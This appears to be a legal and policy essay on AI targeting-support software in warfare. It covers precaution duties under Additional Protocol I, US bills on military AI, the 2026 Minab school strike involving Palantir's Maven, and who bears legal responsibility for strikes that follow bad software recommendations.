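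A system that is worse than an analyst may still be worth using if the two make different mistakes. Suppose analysts find 84% of tanks and the software finds 60%. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that analysts mistake 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks and the software mistakes 5%. If their errors are independent, the result depends on how the military combines their judgments.

| Who must mark a vehicle before it becomes a target | Tanks found | Civilian vehicles wrongly marked |
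|---|---|---|
| The analyst | 84% | 2% |
| The software | 60% | 5% |
| Either of them | 93.6% | 6.9% |
| Both of them | 50.4% | 0.1% |

Requiring the analyst and the software to agree almost eliminates wrong marks, but it misses nearly half of the tanks. A less drastic precaution is for the analyst to take a second look wherever the software disagrees. Among 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the analyst would correctly mark 84 tanks and wrongly mark 20 civilian vehicles. The software would not mark about 34 of those tanks and 19 of those civilian vehicles. By re-examining these 53 vehicles, the analyst could catch up to 19 of the 20 errors. The duty to verify might therefore require the military to use this inferior system as a check on its analysts, but forbid it from replacing them with the system.

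These results depend on the errors being independent. If the analyst and the software study the same blurred picture, or the analyst sees the software's answer first, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Developers therefore have to test the analyst and the software together, in the same order and at the same pace as in actual use.

The tests also have to be large enough. Suppose trained analysts wrongly approve one civilian site in 100. To be 95% confident that the software does no worse, testers would have to show it about 300 civilian sites and find that it wrongly approves none. They would need another 300 for each setting that might change the result, such as snow or dense cities, and arguably after each major update. Collecting so many cases with known answers takes a long time, so militaries should start in peacetime.

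Good results before a war can become outdated during it. An enemy who learns what the software looks for will hide those things or build decoys. A military can respond by restricting the software to conditions in which it has performed well. Wolf points out that rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may attack, can already guide how soldiers classify targets. They could bar a system from use in snow or require a second source in cities.

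### Does targeting software need a weapons review?

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state does this review itself and need not publish the result. Article 36 does not bind the United States as a treaty rule, but Pentagon directives require legal reviews of weapons.

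Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers software that only recommends targets, because the Protocol does not define "means" or "method". The ICRC's 1987 commentary explains that means of warfare are generally weapons, and methods are the ways forces use them. On a narrow reading, a targeting program is neither, because it informs the person who decides, as a map or a pair of binoculars does, and the bomb then used has had its own review. The Harvard manual's definition of means of warfare, which covers weapons, weapon systems and platforms used for attack, gives this reading some support.

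On a broader reading, a program that selects candidates for hundreds of strikes is part of how a military uses its bombs, and so part of a method of warfare. Whether software needs review would depend on its function, so the duty would cover software that scores people for possible attack but not software that schedules fuel deliveries. This reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better, since reviewing the bomb alone cannot reveal that the military is likely to drop it on the wrong house. But the boundary is hard to draw, because staff might use the same language model to summarise a supply report and to draft a strike plan. Reviewers would then have to examine each use of the model rather than the product as a whole.

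Even on the broad reading, a single review suits software poorly. Few targeting programs would be unlawful in every circumstance, so commanders would learn little from a simple pass or fail. They would learn more from a list of conditions, such as approval for vehicles but not people, and the error rates behind it. A review done at purchase also becomes outdated when the developer retrains the model. A state that accepts the narrow reading still needs the same information, because its commanders cannot verify targets properly with a tool whose reliability they don't know.

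### Bills in the US Congress

American lawmakers proposed several laws on military AI in 2026, and they share the problem of where to draw the line between weapons and systems that support decisions. Most of these bills focus on weapons. An earlier proposal from Senator Peter Welch, *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act* (2024), expressly named targeting and decision-support systems.

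Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* covers weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". Those functions closely match what Maven does. But the bill applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so the Pentagon could argue that it doesn't cover separate targeting software.

For the systems it covers, the bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, records detailed enough for a later review, and prompt feedback to operators about the quality of the data. It is weaker on how well people and machines perform together, because it would allow but not require tests of whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a suggestion. The bill also generally exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the reviews it requires before development and fielding.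 A system would therefore get less advance scrutiny if people select the targets, even though they may rely heavily on its advice.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI as far as practicable, under rigorous human oversight. It covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, and would require reviews before development and before fielding. These include a legal review and a plan to detect changes in the environment, the data or the way people use the system.

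Several details of the bill weaken this coverage. One exception, for "systems that are not weapon systems", might exclude targeting software. An autonomous weapon falls into the higher of two risk levels if its failure would endanger human life or safety. An AI capability falls into that level if it uses certain protected personal data, or if its failure would severely impair the Pentagon's mission. The criteria for AI capabilities don't mention danger to civilians, so a program that sometimes listed family homes as targets might fall into the lower level. Each approval would last three years and cover substantially similar variants, even though an update can change a model's error rate within that time. The Pentagon could also waive an updated legal review for a system deployed in a real conflict.

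The bill also includes an exemption that reflects a version of the argument for using the better method. The defence secretary could exempt an autonomous weapon from the rules, including the requirement for continuous human monitoring, after finding it "safer and more reliable" than approved alternatives that people monitor continuously. Congressional defence committees would have 30 days to object. The sponsors' summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), describes a lower standard, under which people must be able to override the system until its reliability is "comparable to manned systems".

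### Slotkin's error-rate test

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* makes the clearest comparison between machines and people. It would forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision. The defence secretary could waive the ban for a year at a time in extraordinary circumstances, but would have to certify that the system is no more likely than trained operators to produce a result the commander did not intend. The comparison would have to use the operators' documented error rate for equivalent tasks in equivalent conditions.

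The test applies only to this waiver, not to software that advises a person, but it is a useful model for decision-support systems because it requires a human baseline. The early versions of Maven would have failed it if judged only by their tank-recognition scores. The test also requires "equivalent conditions", so a developer could not compare software tested in clear weather with analysts tested in snow.

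The test would need changes to work as a general rule for targeting. A commander might order a strike on a depot that has since become a clinic. If the weapon hits the clinic, it has done what the commander intended, and the certification would record no error. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the notice to Congress to include test results on misidentified targets. But an error rate also doesn't show how many cases the software handles. Responsible Statecraft reports another criticism, that the bill never defines "appropriate" human judgment.

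The human baseline may also change. A bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects troops' skills. If analysts who rely on software get worse at recognising targets, a program could pass Slotkin's test without improving. The baseline should therefore come from people who still regularly do the work without the program.

Three House members proposed a simpler safeguard in July. For its first five years as law, their bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This addresses the circular checking that contributed to the Belgrade error, but a source without AI is not necessarily independent, because an analyst could consult the same outdated database the software used.

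| Proposal | Would it cover separate targeting software? | Main requirement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff | Only if it counts as a weapon system | Tests with civilians realistically present | Testing whether operators have time to object is optional |
| Coons and Reed | Possibly | Reviews before development and before fielding | Risk level for software doesn't depend on danger to civilians |
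| Slotkin | The error test would not | Error rate no higher than that of trained operators | Applies only when the Pentagon seeks a waiver |
| House members' bill | Yes, if it generates targets | Verification with a source that does not use AI | Expires after five years |

Senator Gillibrand's bill deals more with what happens after a failure. It would require contractors to report security breaches within 72 hours and unexpected behaviour by their systems within seven days (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Seven days is a long time to leave a faulty program in use during a campaign with hundreds of strikes a day, so the military would need its own faster way to detect and report faults. According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of an AI system's potential harm to civilians before the military deploys it.

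### The defence authorisation act

Congress usually enacts such proposals through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. The act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The 2027 versions went further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, and its AI provisions largely followed the Coons and Reed bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

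The committee's draft would require reviews, realistic tests and a record of failures for autonomous weapons and for military AI used in targeting. It would also require training in how to question and override a system's output. Just Security notes that the draft adopts Slotkin's three prohibitions without her waiver. Dropping the waiver makes the ban on unsupervised lethal force stricter, but it also removes the error-rate test, which was a condition of the waiver.

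The House version would do less but would cover advisory software more clearly. It would require the Pentagon to update its main directive on autonomous weapons to include AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The Pentagon itself would write the detailed rules on testing, auditing and human intervention.

Neither version had become law by the autumn. A Senate vote on whether to begin debate failed in July, with 50 in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared a bill passed by the full House with one approved only by the Senate committee. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a House text dated 8 December, was also still a bill. The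 summer drafts are evidence of what lawmakers wanted, but negotiators can change or drop any provision before the president signs.

### Talks at the United Nations

International negotiations have concentrated on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that nearly all the others support.

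Since 2021 the ICRC has called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For all other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and would require human supervision. In October 2026 the ICRC was still urging governments to act (*AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must*, 2026).

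The discussion of decision-support software is separate from that of autonomous weapons and less advanced. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI, affirming that international law applies to a system from design to use. The resolution is not binding and sets no standard for accuracy or testing. A treaty like the one the ICRC proposes for autonomous weapons would not fill this gap. Its ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would not have covered the reported use of Lavender, because an officer approved each name, even if that took only 20 seconds.

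## What does the strike on the Minab school show about these duties?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The building had been a school for about ten years, but American records still described it as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps military base. Maven reportedly recommended the site as a target. No court has applied Article 57 to the strike, but there is enough evidence to ask which precautions the United States could have taken.

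According to Lawfare, the Pentagon began a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside the chain of command of those involved. O'Connor reports that it had not released the findings by 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the American side therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have spoken to more than one news organisation.

### The attack and the death toll

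The fullest account of the morning is an Associated Press investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, teachers called parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes after leaving. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles are widely reported to have struck the school, but the AP could not confirm the number.

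Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 members of staff, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to the AP, but a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), gives the state media count as 168 children and 14 adults. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Iranian officials put the toll above 175. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted a combined total of at least 178 dead in Minab and Lamerd, another town hit that day. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that 22 of them died in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. Airwars' list is the strongest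 evidence because others can check the names, though it may miss unidentified victims.

### A school filed as a base

The school stood inside the outer wall of the Guard compound and had once been part of the base. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that a fence separating the school from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

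The change was visible from above. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that builders had apparently finished the school's walls and separate entrances by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

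In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes to the building in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Other staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. A US official separately told the AP that an analyst had identified the school up to seven years earlier, but that the people who developed the target did not know. As with the Belgrade embassy, someone had seen a problem, but the warning never reached the people who could act on it.

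Press accounts often blame old satellite images, reportedly seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, after the walls, pitch and playground markings had appeared. Unless the images were too coarse to show these details, their age explains less than those accounts suggest. Someone also needed to look at the building again and check whether its label was still correct.

The Minab record is probably not the only outdated one. The Decoder reports that American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. If an investigation led only to a correction of the Minab record, the cause of the error would remain.

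### What the software did

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the first detailed account of AI's role, largely cleared AI of blame. It relied on former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, who said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list that analysts had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. People would also have reviewed the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. According to this account, analysts missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Much of the account describes how the military normally works, so it is weaker evidence of how this target was handled.

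In September, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis. They said that staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the system, expecting it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. Torpey notes that nobody has explained why they expected this.

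Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality.

David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision in the Minab strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) presents this as his assessment, and Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered the attack. His remark leaves open whether that person had good reason to trust the recommendation.

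These accounts can all be true. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it, Maven ranked the site, and some of its users apparently assumed the ranking included a check that nobody had made. As far as anyone has reported, the software added no false information about the school. But it turned an old entry into a current recommendation, which looks much more like a fresh judgment than the entry did. Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, assumes that the military used Maven and, applying Wolf's scheme, places the failure at the classification stage.

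The United States had made similar deadly mistakes before. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there on misidentified people, which killed ten civilians. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

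The record had been wrong for years, so speed cannot explain the original error, but it may explain why nobody caught it just before the strike. Defense One argues that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate its steps, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack left less time for further confirmation.

### Would a public map have caught the error?

Comparing the target with Google Maps would very probably have raised a doubt, and staff could have done it without AI. At five minutes per site, checking 1,000 targets this way would have taken about 83 hours, roughly a week's work for two people.

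An automatic comparison would have been faster still, but it would have raised some false alarms. Suppose that five of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian, and public maps list four of them. Another 100 genuine military sites also match because a shop or clinic stands next door, so the system would issue 104 alerts. If each took half an hour to resolve, 20 teams could finish in under three hours and might remove four of the five wrong targets, which is a small burden for fixed sites chosen well before a war.

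The comparison would have to use the coordinates of each building. A program that checked only whether the compound contained a Guard base would have found one and reported no problem. A match with a civilian listing should lead to a second look instead of automatic removal from the target list, because an enemy could label a missile store as a kindergarten. A building with no listing may still be civilian, since many homes are unlisted.

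The military already had software for comparing images over time. According to Albergotti's sources, however, analysts would normally have used it only after a human reviewer noticed an anomaly. It was therefore unlikely to catch changes that reviewers had missed, although it was the tool best suited to finding them. It would have made more sense to run the software on every fixed target first and have people review the ones that had changed.

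After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that Central Command had it in February. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

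Even a good alert would have failed if officers could ignore it, as commanders reportedly ignored the warnings about old intelligence. The map comparison would have protected the school only if someone had to resolve the discrepancy before the missiles could launch.

### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

In 2022, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and specialists in civilian harm also worked with the regional commands. Under Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department cut the number of specialists at those commands by more than 90%, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026). It removed specialists from the teams that develop targets and reduced Central Command's group from ten people to one. The letter cites reports that Central Command added staff again to help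 with the war. Torpey reports that none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

The cuts also stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who began working there in 2024, told the AP it was well known at the time that the list was out of date. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general called the civilian-protection efforts largely "inactive".

The analyst's note went astray in 2019, and the specialists did not catch the wrong entry before the cuts began in 2025, so it is not clear that the cuts caused the deaths. Current and former members of the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a larger team would have prevented the deaths. But the cuts removed people whose job was to question such a target, shortly before the military began striking more targets a day than ever.

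| Type of failure | What reportedly went wrong | Would correcting it alone have saved the school? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The target database still listed a military site, and the 2019 note was in a separate tool | Very probably, since military experts say a site identified as a school would have come off the list |
| Software | Maven recommended the site without flagging the old record | Probably, if someone had to act on the alert |
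| Staffing | No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Uncertain |
| Decision | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Probably, if they had ordered a recent image and a search of public sources |

Any of the last three could have compensated for the first. Lawyers looking for a single cause will therefore probably not find one, and each group involved can point to a failure by another.

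### The duties in Article 57, one by one

The case against the United States is strongest on the duty to verify the target, because the target was a fixed building that had been on file for years and the United States helped choose the day of the attack. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) concludes that the strike "almost certainly violates the principle of precaution".

Several groups could have found the error. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the target database, and Central Command's staff developed the target. Reviewers normally check such sites in the last two days before a strike. The commander could also have ordered "target vetting", an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but nobody has publicly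 established whether it took place. If vetting was skipped, the claim that everything feasible was done looks very weak. If it took place, investigators should find out whether the vetting team consulted any source other than the database that contained the error.

*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, criticises people who allege war crimes while key facts are missing. It draws on testimony by Admiral Cooper that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Being on a base makes the mistake easier to understand but doesn't make the school a military objective. When a base has given up some of its buildings, planners have more reason to check each one.

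The argument over the database tends to obscure the duty to choose the least harmful means and methods, which would have applied even if the record had been correct and nobody had aimed at the school. The attack also hit other buildings in the compound while hundreds of pupils were next door on a weekday morning, so planners would still have had to count those pupils as civilians at risk. Attacking at night would have avoided most of that danger. The planners might answer that they needed to surprise Iran's leaders that morning, but whether surprise required hitting this compound in the same hour depends on what was in the other buildings.

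Opinio Juris treats proportionality as irrelevant, because an attacker who makes this kind of mistake has no expected civilian harm to weigh against the anticipated military advantage. It may be more accurate to say that the rule still applied but the mistake made it ineffective, since a commander who believed the building was a barracks would have expected few civilian deaths.

No published evidence suggests that anyone learned the building was a school in time to trigger the duty to cancel the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but by then it was too late. Messages and video from before the impact could show whether anyone had doubts earlier. The duty to warn did little to protect the pupils, because the attackers did not know they were there and would have claimed that a warning would give away the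 attack. Another rule, which the United States disputes is customary law, requires attackers to choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar military advantage. The planners have never revealed what advantage they expected from destroying this building, so outsiders cannot judge whether a less dangerous target would have offered a similar one.

The duty of constant care arguably covers the failures that came before anyone planned the strike, including the missing link between the analyst's tool and the target database. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The narrower duties bind those who plan or decide on an attack, so they might not apply to a manager who left two databases unconnected in 2019.

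Only the Pentagon can supply most of the missing facts. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) lists what an inquiry should establish, including the exact munition, its fuse and explosive yield, and what the mission records and video show. For a case involving software, the list should also include Maven's logs, the date and source of every record it used, and how long each reviewer spent on the file.

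The military had not made full use of its own evidence by July. It completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week, but CNN's sources said that leaders had not ordered the third, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. An official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Central Command had received the investigators' findings in April but let only a handful of officers see the interviews, even though commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. After a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened. A tribunal could draw conclusions against the United States from such silence, as the Mekele commission did against Eritrea.

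### From a failed precaution to a war crime

The UN mission published its findings on 17 September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from a strike next door. It found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and saw no evidence of military use. It also found that the United States had failed to update its databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission called this more than mere negligence and said that the United States had acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

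On that basis the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The mission found that the attackers aimed at the building and took an unjustifiable risk about what it was, which does not mean that anyone knew it was a school and wanted to hit it.

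The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, as a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department gave the findings no credibility. Neither response addressed the evidence on verification. President Trump had first blamed Iran for the strike, and in June he said, "I don't think it was us". The mission's report is not legally binding, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

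Its legal reasoning is also open to challenge. Opinio Juris points out that lawyers usually apply "indiscriminate" to attackers who don't care what they hit, whereas these attackers had selected a particular building. If they honestly believed it belonged to the base, Opinio Juris questions whether they breached the rule of distinction at all. The mission's answer depends on recklessness, the idea that people who attack without checking information they know may be badly out of date have shown a kind of indifference to what is there.

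According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness. The institute considers the failures at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to argue that those involved had not at least accepted the risk. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed would support this conclusion if they covered the Minab file and the commanders saw them. General knowledge that the databases were old is weaker evidence, because it applied to thousands of targets, most of which may have been correctly labelled.

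The mission also attributed awareness to "the US" as a whole. One analyst knew about the school, others knew that the lists were out of date, and an officer approved the strike, but nobody has shown that any one of them knew all of this. Their combined knowledge may be enough to establish that the state failed to take feasible precautions, whereas a prosecutor would need to prove what a particular person knew.

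## Who is answerable when a bad recommendation is followed?

International law distinguishes a state's responsibility from that of commanders for their subordinates' crimes and that of individuals for their own. Each requires different proof, so a strike on the wrong building can put a state in breach of international law even if nobody involved can be held criminally responsible.

### States, commanders and individuals

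Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation if the case demands it. A Hague convention of 1907, which binds the United States, contains almost the same rule. A claimant does not have to identify the person at fault, but the state has a defence if its forces took every feasible precaution and were still wrong.

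The main weakness of state responsibility is enforcement. International courts usually need the consent of the states involved to hear a case, and Ethiopia could bring its claim over Mekele only because a peace agreement had set up the commission. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also notes that scholars have written much less about state responsibility than about whether autonomous weapons leave individuals unaccountable.

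To convict a commander of failing to control subordinates, a prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or had reason to know of it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or punish them (Coco, *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, 2026). Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a military commander can be liable if he or she "should have known" of the crimes, whereas a civilian superior must have known of them or consciously disregarded clear information about them. The ICC's 2024 arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant rely partly on the civilian rule. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the case, if it proceeds far enough, could allow judges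 to examine war crimes involving AI.

Command responsibility requires that a subordinate commit a crime, and software cannot be the subordinate because it is a tool. If an officer honestly believed a false recommendation and so committed no crime, the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one.

Individuals commit war crimes only if they have the mental state that the offence requires. By default, the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge", although Chatham House notes that national law can set a lower standard. The statute contains no offence of failing to verify a target, so a prosecutor would have to prove a different offence, such as intentionally attacking civilians. An officer who sincerely believed a school was a barracks did not intend to attack civilians, however careless the mistake.

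After the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the US military concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. It disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody. General Joseph Votel, then the head of Central Command, explained that the label "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

The crime of launching a disproportionate attack is also narrower than the duty in Article 57, because the Rome Statute requires that the attacker knew the harm would be "clearly" excessive. The word "clearly" protects commanders in close cases, such as the strike on the drone workshop. Reasonable commanders disagreed about whether destroying the workshop justified eight deaths, so a conviction would be very unlikely.

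A footnote to the ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps judges interpret the offences, adds that the attacker must have made the value judgment about whether the harm would be excessive. An officer who accepted a program's rating of "proportionate" could claim never to have made that judgment. Judges might reply that an officer who knew the expected deaths and the value of the target made it by approving the strike. Otherwise, officers could avoid liability by leaving the judgment to the program.

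### One wrong strike and the people behind it

Imagine that software lists a printing shop as a rocket store, with a score of 82. An operator looks at the file for 40 seconds and approves the target without opening the recent photograph attached. The commander had earlier lowered the minimum score from 90 to 80, even though staff had checked a sample of the added proposals and found that a quarter were civilian. The supplier had advertised the system as 97% accurate, but had measured 85% in its own tests in the region. The strike kills nine people at work.

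The operator had seen the advertised figure but not the staff sample, and so believed that about three proposals in 100 were wrong. Failing to open the photograph was careless, but recklessness requires seeing a substantial risk and taking it without justification. The operator might have been reckless if they had gone ahead after noticing customers in the photograph, or after learning that the last five proposals of this kind were wrong.

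The commander knew that about one in four of the added targets was civilian. Whether that is enough for a conviction depends on the court. The ICRC's 1987 commentary treats an attack on civilians as wilful if the attacker, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". The ICTY followed this approach in Galić, and the UN mission also relied on recklessness when it found a war crime at Minab. Coco describes a similar case, in which a general knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters, dismisses the warnings and uses it anyway. Coco thinks the general could be guilty as the direct perpetrator if recklessness is enough. The commander in the printing-shop case has a better defence, that operators were supposed to catch the errors, but it is weak if the commander also set a pace that left them 40 seconds per file.

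The ICC generally requires more than recklessness. Someone who does not want a result must at least know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which its judges have read as near certainty. It is unclear whether a prosecutor could prove that with statistics. If the unit strikes 400 of the added targets, the commander can be practically certain that some are civilian, but the chance that any particular one is civilian is only one in four.

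If certainty that a target list contains at least one error counted as intent, nearly every large air campaign would be criminal. Even if only 1% of targets were wrong, the chance of at least one wrong strike in 400 would be about 98%, including for a list that analysts had drawn up by hand. Under a recklessness test, liability depends on whether the risk was justified. The test can distinguish a commander who accepts one wrong target in 100 after every feasible check from one who accepts one in four to keep the list full.

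| Person | What they could be held to have known | If recklessness is enough | Under the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The score, the advertised accuracy, and that a photograph was available | Probably not guilty | Not guilty if the mistake was honest |
| Commander | That about a quarter of the added targets were civilian | Possibly guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Supplier's staff | That the system was less accurate than advertised | Not guilty unless they knew they were assisting a crime | Probably not guilty |

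The state has the weakest defence. It had the staff sample and the photograph, and it could have tested the product itself, so it very probably failed to do everything feasible. It also could not easily blame a shortage of time that it had created. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that excuse too.

### Does AI create a gap in responsibility?

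Some lawyers think that AI allows unlawful killings for which no one can be held to account. Programmers, officers, companies and politicians contribute to a system, so it is hard to identify one responsible person. Coco calls this the problem of "many hands" and adds a problem of "many things", since the output also depends on large and varied data sets that no single person knows or controls. If users cannot tell how the system reached its answer, a prosecutor will struggle to prove that those users foresaw the mistake. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that targeting errors are likely to come from a series of linked failures by people and machines, and that accountability has to cover the whole system.

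The opposing view is that someone always decides to rely on the system, and that a court can judge that decision. People also choose the cut-off score and how much checking each target gets. This argument is stronger for decision-support systems than for autonomous weapons, because with decision support a person approves each strike. A court could ask whether the commander had seen error rates for local conditions, or had been warned about earlier mistakes, without needing to understand the model's calculations. An officer who knows that nobody can explain the system's output has a reason to look for a second source.

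One possible standard comes from an international political declaration on military AI, under which commanders should "exercise appropriate care". According to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, this means making conscious decisions for each context, informed by the system's function, the user's training and knowledge of the target. The declaration is not binding, but a court could consider similar factors when deciding whether relying on a system was reasonable.

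There is a human decision to examine, as the opposing view holds, but a bad decision is not always a crime. The Kunduz hospital attack led to no prosecutions, so the gap between careless killing and criminal killing existed before targeting software. AI probably widens that gap, because it spreads the relevant knowledge among more people and gives officers better grounds for claiming an honest mistake. For example, an operator who has read that a system is 97% accurate has a stronger excuse than one who guessed.

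Courts or legislators could narrow the gap by punishing negligence as a war crime. Coco thinks this could cover people who design or use AI carelessly. Christine Carpenter, whom Coco discusses, suggests going further and imposing liability without fault for "ultrahazardous" AI attacks. Chatham House objects that "international crime" is too grave a label for liability without fault. In the printing-shop case, liability without fault could mean punishing the operator for the supplier's false claim. Lesser offences in military law, such as dereliction of duty, seem better suited to carelessness.

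Senator Schiff's bill, as Just Security describes it, would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Investigators would then know whom to question first, but the designation would not make that commander guilty of ignoring a fact that nobody had passed on.

### When does the law reach suppliers?

Companies often make choices that later determine who is attacked. Bruun and Goussac (2026) note in *Collaboration without over-reliance* that suppliers help choose a system's training data, its tests and the threshold at which it classifies something as a target. Yet humanitarian law applies primarily to states, and few of these companies advertise any expertise in it. Bruun and Goussac therefore want states to check suppliers' claims independently. The military in the printing-shop case should have asked for the regional test results or run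 its own tests.

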